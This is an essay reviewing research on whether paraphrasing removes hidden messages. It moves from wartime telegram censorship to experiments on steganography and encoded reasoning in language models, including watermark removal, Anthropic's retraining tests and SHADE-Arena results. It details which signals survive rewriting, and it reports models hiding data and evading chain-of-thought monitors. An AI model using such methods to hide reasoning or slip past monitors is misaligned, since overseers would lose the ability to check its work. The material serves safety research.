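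The Army preferred paraphrases shorter than the original. It explained that if a writer merely adds words, an expert can remove them and recover practically the original text. A censor who wants to destroy a signal hidden in the wording faces the same problem. Changing "Father is dead" to "We regret to inform you that Father is dead" leaves the signal word "dead" in place.

The Army trusts both the sender and the addressee, and paraphrases to keep an outsider from matching two versions of an honest message, while a censor rewords to stop a sender he distrusts from getting a hidden message to the addressee. A paraphrase can succeed at one task and fail at the other. If it changes every word except one, the enemy may have little to compare with the enciphered text, but that one word may be the signal a censor needed to remove. The fact that armies routinely paraphrased is therefore not evidence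 that the method stops hidden messages.

The Army also regarded paraphrasing as only partial protection for its ciphers. Its stated aim was to "minimize" what an enemy could learn, and a separate rule prohibited sending even a paraphrase unencrypted unless regulations specifically allowed it.

### Delays, errors and complaints

Every extra step took time. A censor who did not understand a cable could ask the telegraph company, the sender or the addressee to explain it, but the 1965 manual warned that asking the addressee before delivery might reveal that censors were holding the message. Rerouting a cable avoided risky territory, but frequent rerouting disrupted the companies' work. The company charged senders for every word they had filed, including any the censor had taken out.

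Rewording could also make a telegram look coded. In late 1944, British censors suspected that a telegram from London to Basel contained a hidden message about a German town behind Allied lines. Irving, citing a censorship file dated 8 December 1944, reports that another censor had altered the telegram and accidentally arranged its vowels in a mathematical pattern.

This case is much better documented than "Father is dead", and in it the rewording caused a false alarm. An examiner who looks for hidden messages needs the sender's own text, or at least a note that someone has changed it. As a partial remedy, American censors later added groups of letters called passmarks to the headings of some cables, to tell other Allied censors that an earlier office had already cleared them.

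The National Archives' *Records of the Office of Censorship (RG 216)* lists a file of complaints about the censorship of diplomatic mail from Argentina, Spain and Switzerland. By 1965, Army rules required telegraph companies to refer a complaint to the censors if it seemed to involve censorship, and to give only the answers the censors authorised. These sources don't show how many complaints were about rewording. If censors reworded a telegram plausibly and told no one, the sender and addressee would have had little reason to complain.

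### What the records can and cannot show

The records show that censors reworded telegrams and that at least one rewording went wrong, but not how much hidden information rewording stopped. A historian would need to know how many telegrams contained hidden messages, how many of those the censors reworded, and in how many of the reworded ones the addressee could still read the hidden message. There is no sign that either country ran a controlled comparison of reworded and unchanged coded telegrams.

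The censor also couldn't tell whether rewording a telegram had destroyed a hidden message or left it intact, because the telegram looked ordinary either way. He would find out only if the addressee was careless enough to ask about it. The stories that people remembered and repeated are therefore probably unusual.

Cases of detection left far more evidence. Heinz Lüning, a German agent in Havana, wrote 48 letters to Europe, and the Bermuda censors intercepted all but five, according to Kahn. The number that got through is known because the police eventually caught him, and no such total exists for spies who were never caught. The censors identified his letters by their handwriting and secret ink, so the case shows nothing about rewording.

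Kahn describes a test of whether people would notice a hidden message. About a year before Pearl Harbor, an American intelligence officer planted a message about a ship's departure in a national radio interview with Max Baer, a former heavyweight boxing champion. Baer, the announcer, the station manager and the audience all missed it, except for those who already knew. The test gave good reason not to rely on detection, but it did not test rewording, because nobody reworded the interview and checked whether the message survived.

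The archives may still contain more evidence. The National Archives holds an unpublished official history of the Office of Censorship and reports on attempts to evade censorship, and its *Guide to Federal Records* lists 4,340 rolls of microfilm with the texts of intercepted messages. Censors chose those messages because they might interest other government agencies, so they are not a fair sample of the traffic, nor are they a record of which messages censors reworded. Even the Army's 1965 form for recording a censor's action on a cable had boxes for the seven standard actions but none for a change of wording.

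German files might help with part of the problem. If a German office kept both an agent's code and the telegrams it received from him, a historian could compare the telegrams with the originals in American or British files and use the code to see what the censors had destroyed. This would work only for agents whose papers survived on both sides, and it would not show how a different method of rewording would have affected the same telegrams.

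## Experiments on paraphrasing AI text

With AI text, researchers can run the controlled comparison that the wartime records lack. Two detailed studies of this kind seem to disagree. Roger and Greenblatt found that paraphrasing left very little hidden information in a model's answers. Anwar and colleagues found that a mild paraphrase failed to remove five of the six signals they tested, and that a more thorough one damaged the text.

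### A weaker model rewrites a stronger one

Roger and Greenblatt wanted a paraphraser too weak to pass on a hidden message. Such a model may still paraphrase well, because rewording an answer is often easier than working one out. In most of their tests, GPT-4 wrote the answers and the older, cheaper GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased them.

The researchers used 256 general instructions from the AlpacaEval collection, many of them open-ended, and 254 maths questions from the AQUA-RAT collection. They expected the maths to be easier to paraphrase, since a rewriter can keep most of an answer's value by carrying over a few key insights.

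Roger and Greenblatt tried six ways of hiding a random message. Two adapted existing watermarking techniques, which slightly shift a model's word choices throughout a text. The other four used instructions telling the model to hide the message in an invented name, an irrelevant number or the choice of opening sentence, or to devise its own method. The watermarks needed access to the model's internal probabilities, so they were run on Llama 2 7B, a small model. The paraphraser in those tests was at least as strong as the sender, so the results give little evidence of how well a weak paraphraser would work against a strong sender.

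They also compared two sets of instructions for the paraphraser. The plain paraphraser saw only the answer and was told to change its format and phrasing while keeping all the information. The context-aware paraphraser also saw the question and was told to keep only the information relevant to it. Suppose an answer about the benefits of exercise opens with an irrelevant number that carries the hidden message. The plain paraphraser should keep the number because it is part of the information, but the context-aware one can leave it out.

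### How much got through, and at what cost

Before paraphrasing, some of the methods hid several bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, almost all of them got fewer than 2 bits through per answer, by the capacity estimate described earlier. The only methods that got more than 1 bit through were invented names and the model's own devices, and these harmed the answers most. The answers averaged about 750 to 1,300 characters, depending on the model and the questions, so 2 bits per answer is roughly 1.5 to 2.7 bits per kilobyte, in line with the 3 bits per kilobyte given earlier.

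That figure assumes a context-aware paraphraser and a penalty for strange-looking answers. To apply the penalty, they had GPT-3.5 rate how suspicious each answer looked, which caught the blatant cases. They then let the sender check its own answers and replace any suspicious ones with innocent answers. With this change, the invented-name method still got an average of 2 bits per answer past the paraphraser, and it incurred no suspicion penalty and only a small loss of quality.

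Two examples from the experiments show why such messages are hard to stop. In one, the user asked for a password, and the model gave the hidden message as the password. In the other, the message was the name of a town in a short story. The paraphraser copied both. Neither looked out of place, since a password is supposed to look random and a fictional town can have any name.

The quality score was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answer to a reference answer. Paraphrasing lowered both GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores on the general instructions by 8%. On the maths questions, the loss was very small compared with the difference between the two models.

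However, the maths score measured how good the reasoning looked, not whether the final answer was correct. Roger and Greenblatt left correctness out because a final answer is easy to copy, but a paraphraser can still change it. One of their examples asks for the probability of drawing a king and then a heart. The original answer multiplies 1/52 by 1/4 and gets 1/20. The paraphrase gives 1/208, which is the correct product, but the answer should be 1/52. An overseer who read only the paraphrase would not know that the original got the multiplication wrong.

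A context-aware paraphraser might also ignore the stronger model's answer and solve the problem itself. That would remove the hidden message but waste the stronger model's work. Roger and Greenblatt checked for this on the maths questions by comparing the paraphrases with four cruder ways of cleaning an answer:

- deleting GPT-4's reasoning and keeping its final answer
- replacing the reasoning with the same stock text every time
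- having GPT-3.5 write new reasoning, then inserting GPT-4's final answer
- giving GPT-3.5 the final answer as a hint and asking for new reasoning

The context-aware paraphrases scored better than all four and kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, so the paraphraser was using GPT-4's reasoning.

At OpenAI's prices in October 2023, paraphrasing GPT-4's answers with GPT-3.5 added about 5% to the cost. The delay was a bigger problem. GPT-3.5 was only about twice as fast as GPT-4, so an answer took 50% longer to arrive. A smaller paraphraser would reduce the cost and the delay but would probably get the meaning wrong more often.

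### Text that a weak model cannot rewrite

A paraphraser may suspect that a detail hides a message but be unable to replace it. If GPT-4 illustrates an abstract idea with an example, the choice of example could carry a message, and a weaker model may not be able to find another that works. Roger and Greenblatt give the more extreme case of a large prime number in cryptographic code, where the paraphraser may recognise that the number could hide something but be unable to generate a new one.

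In other cases the paraphraser does not know what it can safely change. Swapping two steps in a computer program may make no difference, or it may break the program. Telling which can require a deep understanding of the whole program, so a cautious paraphraser will keep the original order and anything the sender has encoded in it. Roger and Greenblatt did not test code or scientific papers, and they warn that both may be harder to paraphrase. Paraphrasing also does more harm when the user cares about the exact wording, as with a poem.

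They suggest making the sender's text easier to rewrite. An evaluator could penalise an obscure example where a standard one exists, or a prime number that does not come from a common software library. Coding standards could reduce the number of arbitrary choices. These measures limit what the sender can write, so they work more like format restriction than paraphrasing.

The approach also depends on how far the trusted model lags behind the model whose text it rewrites. GPT-3.5 could follow most of what GPT-4 wrote about school-style maths. If the best model that developers can trust not to hide messages falls much further behind, its paraphrases may lose too much of the original text's meaning.

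Roger and Greenblatt also excluded ways of hiding messages by exploiting a particular paraphraser's blind spots or trying to manipulate it with instructions. They reasoned that developers would train the paraphraser after the sender was finished, and could train it to resist such tricks. But Roger and Greenblatt did not do this training, so their results don't show how well an ordinary paraphraser would work against a sender that had learned its weaknesses.

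### Six signals and two paraphrasers

Anwar and colleagues asked whether paraphrasing removes hidden content reliably enough to serve as a test for encoded reasoning. In their experiment, the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B read a loan application and wrote a summary of it. In a separate run, the model received only the summary and decided whether to accept or reject the application.

In this artificial data set, the applicant's nationality, English or Welsh, always determined the correct decision, but the summary could not mention it. The financial facts alone gave the correct decision about 70% of the time, so to do better, the model had to pass the nationality along secretly.

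The researchers trained separate copies of the model to use six signals, two of each kind. The formatting signals were the capitalisation of headings and the style of lists. The wording signals were the choice between two near-synonyms and between active and passive voice. The meaning signals were which topics the summary raised and how it interpreted the applicant's education and job. Every signal carried one bit, and a summary could repeat it wherever the feature occurred.

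An ordinary copy of the model then paraphrased 1,000 new summaries for each signal. Under the mild instructions, adapted from an Anthropic prompt for maths reasoning, it had to standardise the phrasing but keep the structure, length and every detail. Under the aggressive instructions, which included a warning that a message might be in anything from spacing to synonyms, it had to use new vocabulary, new sentence breaks and, where possible, a new order, while keeping all the meaning.

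The table shows how often the receiving model made the correct loan decision. The last column gives the share of texts whose content the aggressive paraphraser damaged, measured in a separate check of 100 texts per signal.

| Signal | Kind | Original text | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase | Texts damaged (aggressive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals in headings | Formatting | 100% | 100% | 61% | 12% |
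| Style of lists | Formatting | 100% | 96% | 74% | 12% |
| Near-synonyms | Wording | 100% | 84% | 38% | 24% |
| Grammatical voice | Wording | 100% | 50% | 52% | 16% |
| Choice of topics | Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95% | 19% |
| Interpretation of facts | Meaning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14% |

The mild paraphraser stopped only the signal in the grammatical voice. It kept between 46% and 74% of the originals' two-word sequences, so it mostly rearranged existing phrases. It also kept the capitals in the headings.

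The aggressive paraphraser disrupted all the formatting and wording signals but, as expected, had little effect on the meaning signals. In the summaries where the signal lay in the interpretation of facts, 83% of the two-word sequences were new after paraphrasing, yet the receiver still made every decision correctly.

### Reading scores below 70% and below 50%

The scores between 50% and 100% need careful interpretation. A reader who did not know about the signals could get about 70% right by looking at the finances, so the 74% for list style does not show that much of the signal survived. A score of 61% does not show that the signal was gone either, because the receiving model could fall well below 70% without it. The model had always been able to use the signal in training, so training put little pressure on it to learn to judge the finances.

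Guessing would score 50%, so the paraphrase had misled the receiver, which scored 38%. As in the story about "dead" and "deceased", the paraphraser may have avoided the original word and chosen a near-synonym with the opposite meaning in the code. A receiver told that its decisions were usually wrong could reverse them all and be right 62% of the time, but judging by the finances would still be more accurate.

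Anwar and colleagues tested this directly by training a Sentinel, a reader without the code, on ordinary summaries. On the original texts, the receiver beat the Sentinel by 27 to 52 percentage points, depending on the signal. After aggressive paraphrasing, the receiver was 32 points behind on near-synonyms and 21 points behind on grammatical voice. The Sentinel's accuracy barely changed, so the receiver fell behind because its own accuracy dropped, and it now did worse than if it had never learned the code. On the two meaning signals, the receiver still led by 42 and 30 points.

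### How aggressive paraphrasing changed the facts

Anwar and colleagues had a model compare each paraphrase with its original to check for damage. The model found damage in 16% of the aggressive paraphrases overall and in about 3% of the mild ones. Its judgements are only approximate, but many of the errors in the paraphrases are obvious.

In one summary, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of $18,742. Twelve years of self-employment became "a decade and a half", and a full-time job became a permanent one. One paraphrase left out nearly all of the section on the applicant's employment, and two others each dropped all three exact dollar amounts in the original. These errors occurred despite instructions to preserve every fact.

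The damage also affected the Sentinel's decisions. Anwar and colleagues gave it 2,000 summaries without hidden signals, before and after aggressive paraphrasing. Its overall accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%, but this masked a larger drop, from 67% to 59%, on applications it should have rejected. On those it should have accepted, accuracy rose from 71% to 74%. The paraphrases had blurred or dropped warning signs such as high expenses, which made applicants look safer than they were.

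Anwar and colleagues planted all six signals deliberately, with clear examples. They note that signals a model develops by itself may be less consistent and easier to disrupt. Loan summaries also leave a lot of room for interpretation. A maths solution leaves less, although the choice of which approach to try first could still carry a message. The experiment therefore shows that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would fail in real use.

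### Training a paraphraser to expose a code

Anwar and colleagues had more success with a paraphraser they trained for the job. They used the model described earlier, which tracks coin flips in code words, and a Sentinel that did not know those words.

They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to paraphrase this reasoning. They rewarded it for reducing the steganographic gap and penalized it whenever the receiver went from a right answer to a wrong one. The penalty was meant to stop the paraphraser from closing the gap by destroying the information.

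The normalised gap fell from 0.93 without paraphrasing to 0.06 with the trained paraphraser. The receiver's benefit from the reasoning stayed at 51 percentage points, while the Sentinel's rose from about 4 points to 48. In the sample outputs, the paraphraser had replaced the code words with plain "heads" and "tails". A second paraphraser, trained with the same penalty but no reward for closing the gap, left it at 0.91, so the reduction came from the reward.

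This would not help an overseer stop the information from reaching another model, since the receiver could use the paraphrase just as well as the original.

It was also an easy case in some ways, because the code words stood out and the paraphraser's instructions included a warning that the text might contain some. Training required access to the receiver, a suitable Sentinel and a task with known answers. Anwar and colleagues did not try the method on the six loan signals, so nobody knows whether it would work on a hidden signal in ordinary-looking prose.

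### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. Roger and Greenblatt count how many bits get through, while Anwar and colleagues test whether the receiver can still make the right decision. Each loan summary carried one bit. If that bit always gets through, the capacity is 1 bit per text, which is within Roger and Greenblatt's limit of 2 bits per answer. The example summaries range from under 300 characters to over 1,000, so the capacity is roughly 1 to 4 bits per kilobyte. A signal that always survives in the loan experiment could therefore be almost negligible by Roger and Greenblatt's measure.

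The studies also gave their paraphrasers different instructions. Roger and Greenblatt's context-aware paraphraser could discard anything irrelevant to the question. Both of Anwar and colleagues' paraphrasers had to keep all the meaning, and neither was given the loan application. Neither study tested this, but a paraphraser given the application might have removed topics with no basis in it. It would have had more trouble removing a plausible but biased interpretation of a real fact.

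The quality figures are not comparable either, because Roger and Greenblatt's judge chose the better of two answers, while Anwar and colleagues' judge looked for changed, missing and invented facts. A fluent paraphrase that turns annual expenses into monthly ones could do well on the first test and fail the second.

Together, the results suggest that paraphrasing is much better at stopping long messages than short ones. It offers little protection when a one-bit message is enough, especially if the sender can express that bit through the content.

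### What paraphrasing does to watermarks

Text watermarks provide further evidence. A watermark is a pattern in a model's word choices that lets a detector with the right key recognise the model's text. It is a wording signal, but its designers want it to survive editing, and it often only has to indicate whether the model wrote the text.

Many watermark detectors look at each word together with several words before it. The thesis *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) explains that replacing any word in this window can therefore remove evidence of the watermark. A longer window allows better-sounding text but makes the watermark easier to break. Translating the text into another language and back can weaken the watermark in the same way.

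In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a single paraphrase by a model from another family reduced detection to 35% of the watermarked texts from one model and 57% from another. The detector wrongly flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased innocent texts. The paraphrases stayed fairly close to the originals in meaning, scoring 0.63 on a scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical texts score 1. Two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13.

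Repeating the paraphrase removes more. The experiments in *OpenMarkX* (2025) used two watermarks on passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, with detectors set to flag about 1% of human texts by mistake:

| Rewriting | Detected, first watermark | Detected, second watermark |
|---|---|---|
| One paraphrase | 25% | 32% |
| Three paraphrases in a row | 12% | 17% |
| Best of eight versions, chosen with the detector's help | 0% | 3% |

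Only a rewriter with access to the detector or its key came close to removing the watermarks completely. An overseer looking for an unknown signal has neither, so the first two rows better match the overseer's situation.

Low detection rates can also understate how much of the pattern remains, because a detector set to avoid false alarms does not flag text on weak evidence. In another *OpenMarkX* test, which paraphrased text with a program called DIPPER, the detector for the stronger watermark still scored a marked passage above an unmarked one 87% to 90% of the time. A receiver who can tolerate some errors, or combine several texts, could use a trace that weak.

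Repetition also helps hidden messages survive. In another thesis, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), a model based on Llama 8B hid bits throughout its output. A decoder that ignored the part carrying the first 64 bits still read 95.8% of the later bits correctly. The thesis concludes that a defence needs significant paraphrasing. The evidence is indirect because the test skipped the beginning of the text instead of rewording it.

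Thorough rewriting usually damages the text here too. *Vaporizer* (2026) tested attacks on watermarks with 100 prompts, and every successful removal made the meaning, readability or grammar worse. An example in *RMCW* (2026) compares two ways of rewriting a news report. A program that replaced single words with dictionary synonyms changed "at" to "atomic number 85", presumably because At is the chemical symbol for astatine. A paraphrase of the whole document was much more readable and probably left less of the watermark, but it altered names, gave wrong locations and added unsupported details.

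Some texts, such as translations, can be worded well in relatively few ways, which leaves a paraphraser few good alternatives. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) reports that paraphrases of translations were often poor. The limited choice also makes it harder for the sender to hide much in the wording.

### Undoing a paraphrase

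A receiver may be able to recover some of the original wording. In *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2024) had three language models paraphrase many Reddit comments, then trained another model to recover each original from its paraphrase. Their aim was to help detectors of AI-written text.

They measured success with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many word sequences two texts share. The table shows how closely the paraphrases and reconstructions matched the original comments.

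| Original comment | Paraphrase | One reconstruction | Best of 100 reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 17 | 34 | 51 |
| Written by a person | 8 | 13 | 25 |
| Written by a person, paraphrased by GPT-4 | 21 | 26 | 41 |

For AI text, a single reconstruction doubled the overlap with the original. The best of 100 reconstructions overlapped even more, but a receiver without the original would not know which one was best. The reconstructions still helped detectors. On a test set of Reddit comments, the chance that a detector called Binoculars would rank an AI text above a human one rose from 77% to 89%.

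Rivera Soto and colleagues did not test hidden messages, and these figures probably overstate the danger that one could be recovered from a paraphrase. The model can restore a phrase because the phrase was a likely one. AI text is more predictable than human text, which helps to explain its higher scores. A hidden message depends on choices that the receiver cannot predict, and no model can recover those choices if the paraphrase has removed every trace of them.

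But real paraphrasers leave traces that a receiver can learn to read. Anwar and colleagues trained their receivers only on original summaries, so a receiver also trained on paraphrases might have scored higher. Rivera Soto and colleagues found that models could not undo their own paraphrases when simply asked to, so this skill seems to need training.

Within the tested range, making the paraphraser's word choices more random hardly changed the results. Switching to an unfamiliar paraphraser may not help much either. The inversion model was not trained on GPT-4's paraphrases, yet it still recovered some of the original wording from them.

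## Rewriting text before a model is trained on it

Developers can also paraphrase text before they train a model on it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this to check whether a model's chain of thought contains encoded reasoning. Paraphrasing might also stop one model from passing its traits to another through training data, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Testing for encoded reasoning by retraining

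Fabien Roger of Anthropic devised the test in 2025 and first applied it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To build such a model, developers first train a base model to predict text. Later they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever it did when it got the answer right. This rewards any habit that helps, so a hidden code could develop without anyone intending it. The base model has not been through this stage, so it should not have learned the code.

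The test has four steps:

1. Roger collected 10,000 chains of thought in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved a maths problem correctly.
2. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased them.
3. Roger trained one copy of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet base model on the originals and another copy on the paraphrases.
4. Both copies then answered problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and Roger compared their accuracy over 1,500 answers.

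The two copies scored almost the same. If the original model had, for example, stored an intermediate result by choosing a numbered list over a bulleted one and used it later, paraphrasing should have scrambled that choice and the copy trained on the paraphrases should have done worse. Roger concluded that encoded reasoning did not play a significant role in this model's work on MATH.

Paraphrasing each paragraph as the model writes it, and making the model continue from the paraphrase, would be simpler than retraining, but unfamiliar text can distract a model even if the text contains no code. Accuracy on MATH fell by 7% when Roger only asked the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing. Retraining avoids this problem because the copy learns to reason in the paraphrased style from the start.

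### The controls

Equal scores would mean little if the model could solve the problems without its chain of thought. Roger therefore trained one copy to answer with an empty chain of thought and another to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Counting lets a model do more computation before it answers but contains no reasoning. Both copies did poorly, so the written reasoning was helping the model solve the problems.

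Roger also deleted words at random from the chains of thought before training a smaller base model on them. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. If the originals contained a fragile code, the deletions should have lowered accuracy more for them than for the paraphrases, but there was no significant difference. Roger considered this result ambiguous because base models have trouble imitating badly damaged text, whatever it contains.

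Two other variations had little effect on the conclusion. Paraphrasing the text in separate chunks, which made its style less consistent, slightly lowered scores. Weaker base models scored much lower, but about the same on originals and paraphrases.

In the sample texts, the paraphraser sometimes changed too little and sometimes changed the meaning. It copied the opening of a geometry solution almost word for word and kept the equations in their original order. In another sample, Claude had correctly found that the cosecant of 330° is −2 and then decided to double-check. The paraphrase replaced the decision to double-check with "This is wrong." The copy trained on such paraphrases learned to reject correct steps of its own, though evidently this did not reduce its accuracy much.

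### The test in Anthropic's system cards

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a published report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic repeated Roger's test with the same paraphraser. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic switched to a paraphraser based on the newer Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions that made it copy large chunks less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, used Claude Sonnet 4 again.

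| Model tested | Paraphraser | Chains of thought | Maths test | Originals and paraphrases compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10,000 | MATH | Very close |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11,000 | AIME 2025 | Very similar |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 11,000 | AIME 2025 | Very similar |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Sonnet 4 | 9,000 | Internal benchmark | Very similar |

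AIME is an American competition for strong high-school students. Because the test is expensive, Anthropic ran it on versions of the model from before training ended. Most of the reinforcement learning was already complete by then, and Anthropic expects a code to develop gradually, if at all.

Anwar and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no other leading developer had publicly reported a test for encoded reasoning. Such tests may not be a permanent practice at Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists no section on encoded content. Its section on the reliability of the safety assessment covers analyses of the model's internal activity and checks for deliberate underperformance.

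Chance limits how small an effect the test can detect. Each copy of the two Opus models answered every AIME question 16 times, which makes 480 answers if Anthropic used all 30 of that year's questions. If about 90% of the answers were right and the answers are treated as independent, a difference of less than about 4 percentage points could easily be due to chance. For Roger's 1,500 answers, that threshold is about 2 points. A code that determined whether the model got one problem in a hundred right would go unnoticed.

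### Two readings of every result

Anwar and colleagues argue that either result of the test has two possible explanations. If the two copies score equally, the originals may have contained no code, or the code may have survived the paraphrasing. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code, or it may have damaged the ordinary reasoning. They conclude that the test is a poor way to look for encoded reasoning.

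The published results are all of the first kind, so the practical question is whether a code could have survived the rewriting. Some signals can survive. In the loan experiment, a mild paraphraser with instructions adapted from Roger's removed only one of six planted signals. That paraphraser was a different model working on a different kind of text, so the experiment does not show how much Claude Sonnet 4 would fail to remove from a maths solution.

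Roger had already conceded that a paraphraser might change too little, or change the text in a way that a model could learn to reverse. To reduce this risk, the paraphraser followed rules for standardising the text and chose its words partly at random. Roger also acknowledged that paraphrases in an unusual style could be harder to learn from, which would lower the score even if no code was involved, so the instructions asked for common formatting.

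A code might also help only during the original training. The model could use it to discover good methods, then write those methods out openly and no longer need the code. A copy trained on the paraphrases would learn the methods and score well. Roger noted that this would be surprising, because the code would have to be useful for learning but unnecessary afterwards.

Anwar and colleagues also point out that the base model might be unable to learn the code from a few thousand examples. Neither copy would then benefit from the code, so both would score the same even though the original model relied on it. Roger replies that the copy trained on the originals would then have done much worse than the model that wrote them, but the gap was small. This is a good answer for any code that contributes a lot to the score. Anthropic also found a small gap for Opus 4.5, and suggests that it may have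 come from cutting the answers shown to the user down to the final result.

None of the controls measures how much hidden information gets past the paraphraser. Researchers could check for this by planting a known code in the chains of thought, making sure it helps with the problems, and running the whole procedure. If the scores still came out equal, the test would have missed the code. Anwar and colleagues tested the paraphrasing step with planted signals but did not retrain a model on the paraphrased text.

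Equal scores make damage to the content less of a worry, because damage would normally lower the score of the copy trained on the paraphrases. Damage could be hidden only if something else raised that score by a similar amount. For example, standardised text might be easier to learn from, which could also hide the loss of a code.

Anthropic concludes that information the paraphraser did not preserve contributed little to the model's performance, which follows from the results, within the margin of error. It also concludes that most of the information the model uses for maths is likely to be understandable to humans. This is much less certain, because it assumes that people can understand whatever survives a paraphrase. That assumption is reasonable for the steps of an algebra problem, but it was false for the loan summaries, where the choice of topics survived and conveyed information to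 the receiver that an ordinary reader could not see.

The test also can detect only codes that help with maths. A model might mark its text to show that it suspects a test, or to leave a message for a later model, without getting any more problems right. Retraining would not detect such a mark even if the paraphraser removed it. The steganographic gap has a similar weakness, but the overseer can choose the task.

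The results are therefore good evidence that these Claude models did not depend heavily on a code in the wording or layout of their maths, but they provide little evidence about short messages or work outside maths.

### What current models can hide

Another way to judge the risk is to test whether models can hide something when asked. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) tested 28 models from six families. Each had to answer an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, while hiding a sequence of numbers in the initial letters of its text. The model had to work out the sequence from a short rule, so it had to count in secret as well as hide the result. Karpov turned off private reasoning wherever possible.

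Most models did badly. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, hid short sequences fairly well but lost track of longer ones:

| Digits to hide | Numbers correct, on average | Whole sequence correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 54% |
| 8 | 78% | 54% |
| 16 | 29% | 0% |
| 26 | 19% | 0% |

A model guessing at random would get about 6% of the digits right. Averaged over all lengths, accuracy rose with newer versions of Claude Opus, from 43% for Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5. The GPT-5 models did worse than GPT-4.1, partly because they refused more often. In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 refused but then partly carried out the hidden task.

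Karpov also gave five models problems harder than counting, in arithmetic and school maths, and told them to hide their reasoning. In 83 trials, none of them hid a correct chain of reasoning. Some ignored the instruction, and others produced text that looked like a code but contained nothing. GPT-5.2 twice reached the right answer, but its hidden text did not contain the working, so it had probably solved the problem internally.

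By September 2026 the evidence had changed somewhat, because GPT-5.5 had succeeded on Schulz and colleagues' packing puzzle. The models in both studies were told to hide their work, so the results show their ability to do so but not whether they are inclined to.

Training can make a model inclined to disguise what it writes. Anwar and colleagues describe an experiment by Skaf and colleagues (2025), who trained a small Qwen model to solve reasoning tasks while a simple program penalised certain words and characters in its chain of thought. The model learned to replace them with synonyms and look-alike characters. This is one reason for developers not to reward or penalise a model for what its chain of thought contains. Anthropic writes that the reinforcement learning for Opus 4.5 did neither. For Opus 4.6, a technical error caused the content of the reasoning to be rewarded or penalised in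 fewer than 0.01% of training episodes.

Developers can also use training to discourage private codes. In tandem training, proposed by West and colleagues in 2025, a weaker model writes some of the words in the stronger model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning. The stronger model has to reason in a way that still works after these interruptions, so a private code becomes a handicap. According to Anwar and colleagues, this lowered the stronger model's accuracy, but not to the level of the weaker one. Tandem training does the rewriting during training, whereas Roger's test does it only afterwards.

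### Reasoning that never appears in the text

A model that can work something out internally does not need to hide it in its text. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning. OpenAI's November 2026 study found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage that produces the base model.

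Anthropic's system cards give a practical example from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that reads its reasoning. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in 74% of its chains of thought, and Opus 4.6 in 26%. Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected 18% of the time, more often than earlier models.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a stronger monitor. Mythos Preview evaded it about 4–5% of the time, compared with 0–3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview could think at length, its written reasoning covered the main task without naming the side task, whereas the other models revealed the side task more often when they thought longer. A paraphrase of Mythos Preview's reasoning would have looked just as innocent. In the same card, Anthropic warns that the likely absence of encoded reasoning does not mean the model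 always writes down the information a monitor needs.

This also affects how to interpret the retraining test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did poorly when it could only count before answering, which showed that it needed its written reasoning. The sections on encoded content for the three later models do not report this control. If a newer model could solve most of the problems without writing anything useful, the two copies would score the same no matter what the paraphraser removed.

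### How traits pass through unrelated data

Models often learn from text that other models wrote. Early in its training, for example, Opus 4.6 learned from the reasoning of earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5. Such text may contain information that neither the model that wrote it nor its readers detect.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment. Cloud's team instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls and trained a "student", another copy of the same model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before the training.

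The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or chains of thought about maths. Students picked up not only harmless preferences but also broadly harmful behaviour from teachers that had acquired it in training, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations.

This can happen without anyone devising a code, because teacher and student begin with almost identical internal settings. When the student learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, it tends to change in the same direction as the teacher. According to research summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), an instruction to love owls has much the same effect as adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, and the student learns a pattern that points in a similar direction.

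The same summary reports that most of the effect depends on a few places in the text, called divergence tokens, where teachers with different traits would have written something different. When researchers left those places out of training, the transfer mostly disappeared.

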